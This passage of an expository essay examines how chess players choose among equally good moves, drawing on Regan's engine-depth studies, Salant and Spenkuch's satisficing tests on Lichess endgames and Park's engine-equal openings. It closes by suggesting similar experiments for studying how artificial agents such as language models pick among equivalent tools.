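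This can also explain the odd result for a difference of 0.01. If the deeper search scores B at 0.26, the engine lists B first. A player who looks no deeper than the shallow search still prefers A, so fewer players choose the first-listed move.

Regan and Tamal Biswas found separate evidence that people respond to these shallower values. In *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), Regan describes a measure of how much a move's value rises as the search deepens. Players rated around 2700 found the best move about 70% of the time when its value rose little, but only 30% of the time when it rose a lot.

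They also studied over a million moves from real games to see how deep an engine must search to detect players' mistakes. In the 2008 world championship, Vladimir Kramnik made a capture that Stockfish rated favourably at depths 9 to 14. At depth 15, the engine found the reply that Viswanathan Anand used to win. On average, the depth needed to expose a mistake rose steadily with the player's rating, from near zero for novices to just over 10 for the best players. This depth was lower when players were short of time.

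This evidence is about mistakes and hard-to-find best moves rather than ties, so it supports the explanation only indirectly. A more direct test would be to take pairs of moves that tie at full depth and group them by which move was ahead at each shallower depth. If the explanation is right, players should split about evenly when neither move was ever clearly ahead.

Regan has since revised one part of the 2012 result. He writes in his University at Buffalo course notes, *CSE702 Spring 2025 Week 5* (2025), that the pattern does depend on rating. He also changed the model's correction for ties from 0.58 to 0.616 as he moved to newer engines, so 58% is not a constant of human choice. His current model uses values from shallower engine searches to predict what players will do, and only the deepest values to judge how well they played. It sometimes predicts that an inferior move will be the most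 popular, on the principle that weaker players are more easily distracted by "shiny objects".

### Good enough or best

The 58% pattern may not reflect choices between truly equal moves, because a still deeper search might show that the first-listed move is better. Salant and Spenkuch (2024), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, avoided this problem by using endgames with at most six pieces, for which the result of every move is known exactly. They analysed about 227 million choices by roughly 237,000 experienced players on the website Lichess. Every position had at least one winning move and at least one that gave up the win.

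Players usually had many correct moves to choose from. The average position had 20.6 legal moves, of which 15.5 kept the win. Players gave up the win 6% of the time, about a quarter as often as they would have by moving at random, so they mostly chose among winning moves.

Salant and Spenkuch wanted to know whether players favour winning moves that are easier to evaluate. They measured difficulty in two ways:

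- **Depth** is the number of moves to checkmate if the winner plays as fast as possible and the loser resists as long as possible.
- **Width** is the number of replies the opponent has immediately after the move.

In a test of these measures, 3,966 online chess players saw a series of positions with one move highlighted and judged whether it was winning, drawing or losing. Each additional move of depth raised the error rate by about 0.6 percentage points. Greater width also raised the error rate, but by less.

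In the real games, players chose harder winning moves less often. They were about 14 percentage points less likely to choose a winning move when it was 18 moves (one standard deviation) deeper than another, with the other available moves held fixed.

This pattern fits *satisficing*, a term from the economist Herbert Simon. A satisficer looks at options one at a time and takes the first that seems good enough, while a maximiser evaluates several and takes the one that seems best. Both can misjudge an option, especially a complicated one.

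The two methods make opposite predictions about the *other* winning moves when one becomes harder to evaluate. Suppose there are three equally good moves, A, B and C, and the player's impression of each is its true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The satisficer examines them in random order, accepts any that seems at most 1 below the true value, and takes the last one if none passes. Now let A become more complicated, so that its noise doubles:

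| | Chooses A | Chooses B | Chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either method, before the change | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Satisficer, after | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Maximiser, after | 40% | 30% | 30% |

Extra noise makes A more likely to fall below the satisficer's threshold, so the satisficer moves on to B or C more often. A maximiser instead chooses A more often, because the noise makes A more likely to look better than all the other moves. The test needs at least three moves, because a maximiser with only two equally good moves would still choose each one half the time.

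Salant and Spenkuch prove a general version of this result and find that the chess data match satisficing. When one winning move was harder to evaluate, players chose the other winning moves more often. They did so even in positions with ten or fewer legal moves and in games with long time limits, where comparing all the moves should be easier.

They then tested each of the 61,337 players with at least 1,000 recorded choices. For more than 80% of these players, they rejected the hypothesis of maximising at the 5% significance level. The average result therefore doesn't come from a small group of careless players.

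A player who cares only about the result of the game can still show a strong, regular pattern in choosing among equally good moves. Someone who repeatedly chooses simple wins may just stop looking once they find a winning move, without having any preference for simplicity.

### Do players prefer quick or safe wins?

A preference for quick wins could produce much of the same pattern, because a player who also wants to finish early does not consider a win in 5 moves and a win in 40 equally good.

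In the first of two tests, Salant and Spenkuch looked at positions where every winning move was at least 50 moves from checkmate, so players could hardly tell which win was fastest. The results still pointed to satisficing.

The second check compared moves with the same depth but different widths. A wider move gives the opponent more replies, so there are more ways to go wrong, and games after wider moves ended slightly sooner. A player who wants a quick win should therefore favour the wider move, but players avoided it. This is good evidence that a preference for quick wins doesn't explain the whole pattern.

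Players may also sensibly choose a simpler win because it is safer, and this explanation is harder to dismiss. Action value assumes perfect play afterwards, but these players sometimes make mistakes, and they won only 74% of their games after choosing a winning move. Moves that are tied for a perfect player may therefore not be tied for them, and a maximiser who accounts for the risk could also switch to B or C when A becomes more complicated.

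The width check counts somewhat against this explanation too, since wider moves led to shorter games, though shorter games aren't necessarily safer. A direct test would compare how often similar players won after each kind of move.

### Positions that are equal only for the engine

Openings provide clearer evidence that positions an engine scores as equal may not be equal for people. Jesung Park's *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) examines 1,661 common opening positions that Stockfish 18 scored within 0.10 of zero, and compares the results of Lichess games that reached each position with the results predicted from the players' ratings.

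Many positions consistently favoured one side, though typically by only about two percentage points of expected score. Park split the players' accounts into two separate groups and measured each position in both. Among positions from the same opening family, one where White scored a percentage point higher in the first group scored 0.69 points higher for White in the second, on average. For the most popular positions, which had the most data, the figure rose to 0.94. The advantages also reappeared in games played eight months later.

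In 71 positions, the advantage was at least five points in both groups, roughly what a player gains from being rated 50 points higher. A player may aim for one such position because similar players tend to win from it. An evaluator who treats two such positions as tied could mistake that sensible choice for a harmless habit.

The side with worse results also thought longer. In the positions with the largest consistent advantages, it spent about two thirds more time on its next move than the favoured side. One explanation is that its position is harder to play. But the favoured side also moved faster than players in comparable balanced positions, which suggests that it may have prepared the opening in advance. Park can't separate these explanations because players choose their own openings. He plans an experiment that randomly assigns players to both sides of a position.

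### What the records leave open

The other studies have the same difficulty, because players choose which positions they reach as well as which moves they make there. Regan and colleagues found that positions in human games offer fewer reasonable moves than positions in games between computers, even when the humans had engine help. Human records may therefore contain fewer ties than an agent with a different style would encounter.

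The records also show only the move a player made, not which other moves the player considered or whether the player noticed that two were equally good. A player who overlooks a winning move leaves the same record as one who sees it but dislikes it.

A researcher also can't add a small bonus to a move in a finished game, as the small-improvement test requires. The natural differences of 0.01 to 0.03 pawns in Regan's data can't replace that bonus. They fail the test's control because people probably can't see a difference of a hundredth of a pawn.

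An experimenter could learn more by giving players the same position with different amounts of thinking time. If a player's favourite among several tied moves changes with more time, limited search is a likely cause of the earlier choice. If it stays the same after the player has examined every move and recognised the tie, a preference or habit becomes more plausible.

### From people to artificial agents

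The idea of limited search applies to artificial agents more readily than the 58% figure, which comes from people and depends on how particular engines order their moves. An agent that considers options one at a time and stops at the first adequate one will favour whatever it notices early or can check easily, so a language model might use a familiar tool even if an unfamiliar one would work just as well.

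Other patterns in human chess are much weaker in engine play. Regan and colleagues report that people make larger errors when either side is well ahead, and that this effect is much weaker in games between computers. At the same engine evaluation, people also score 2–3% worse when it is their turn than when it is their opponent's, probably because the player to move has the first chance to blunder. This effect is nearly absent for computers. The programs studied were conventional chess engines, and a language model could differ from both them and people.

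The cause of a tie-breaking pattern is easier to find in an artificial agent than in a human player, because an evaluator can restart the agent from the same situation many times. The evaluator can vary how long the agent reasons, shuffle the options, and see which ones it examined before it stopped.

Salant and Spenkuch's test could also work outside chess. It requires a known set of options, a ranking of their values and a measure of how hard each one is to evaluate. For example, an evaluator could offer an agent three tools that work equally well, then make one tool's documentation longer and harder to follow without changing what the tool does. If the agent uses the other two more often, that would be consistent with satisficing, but also with the agent reasonably expecting to make more mistakes with a badly documented tool. The evaluator should therefore also measure how often the agent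 succeeds with each tool when it is the only one available.
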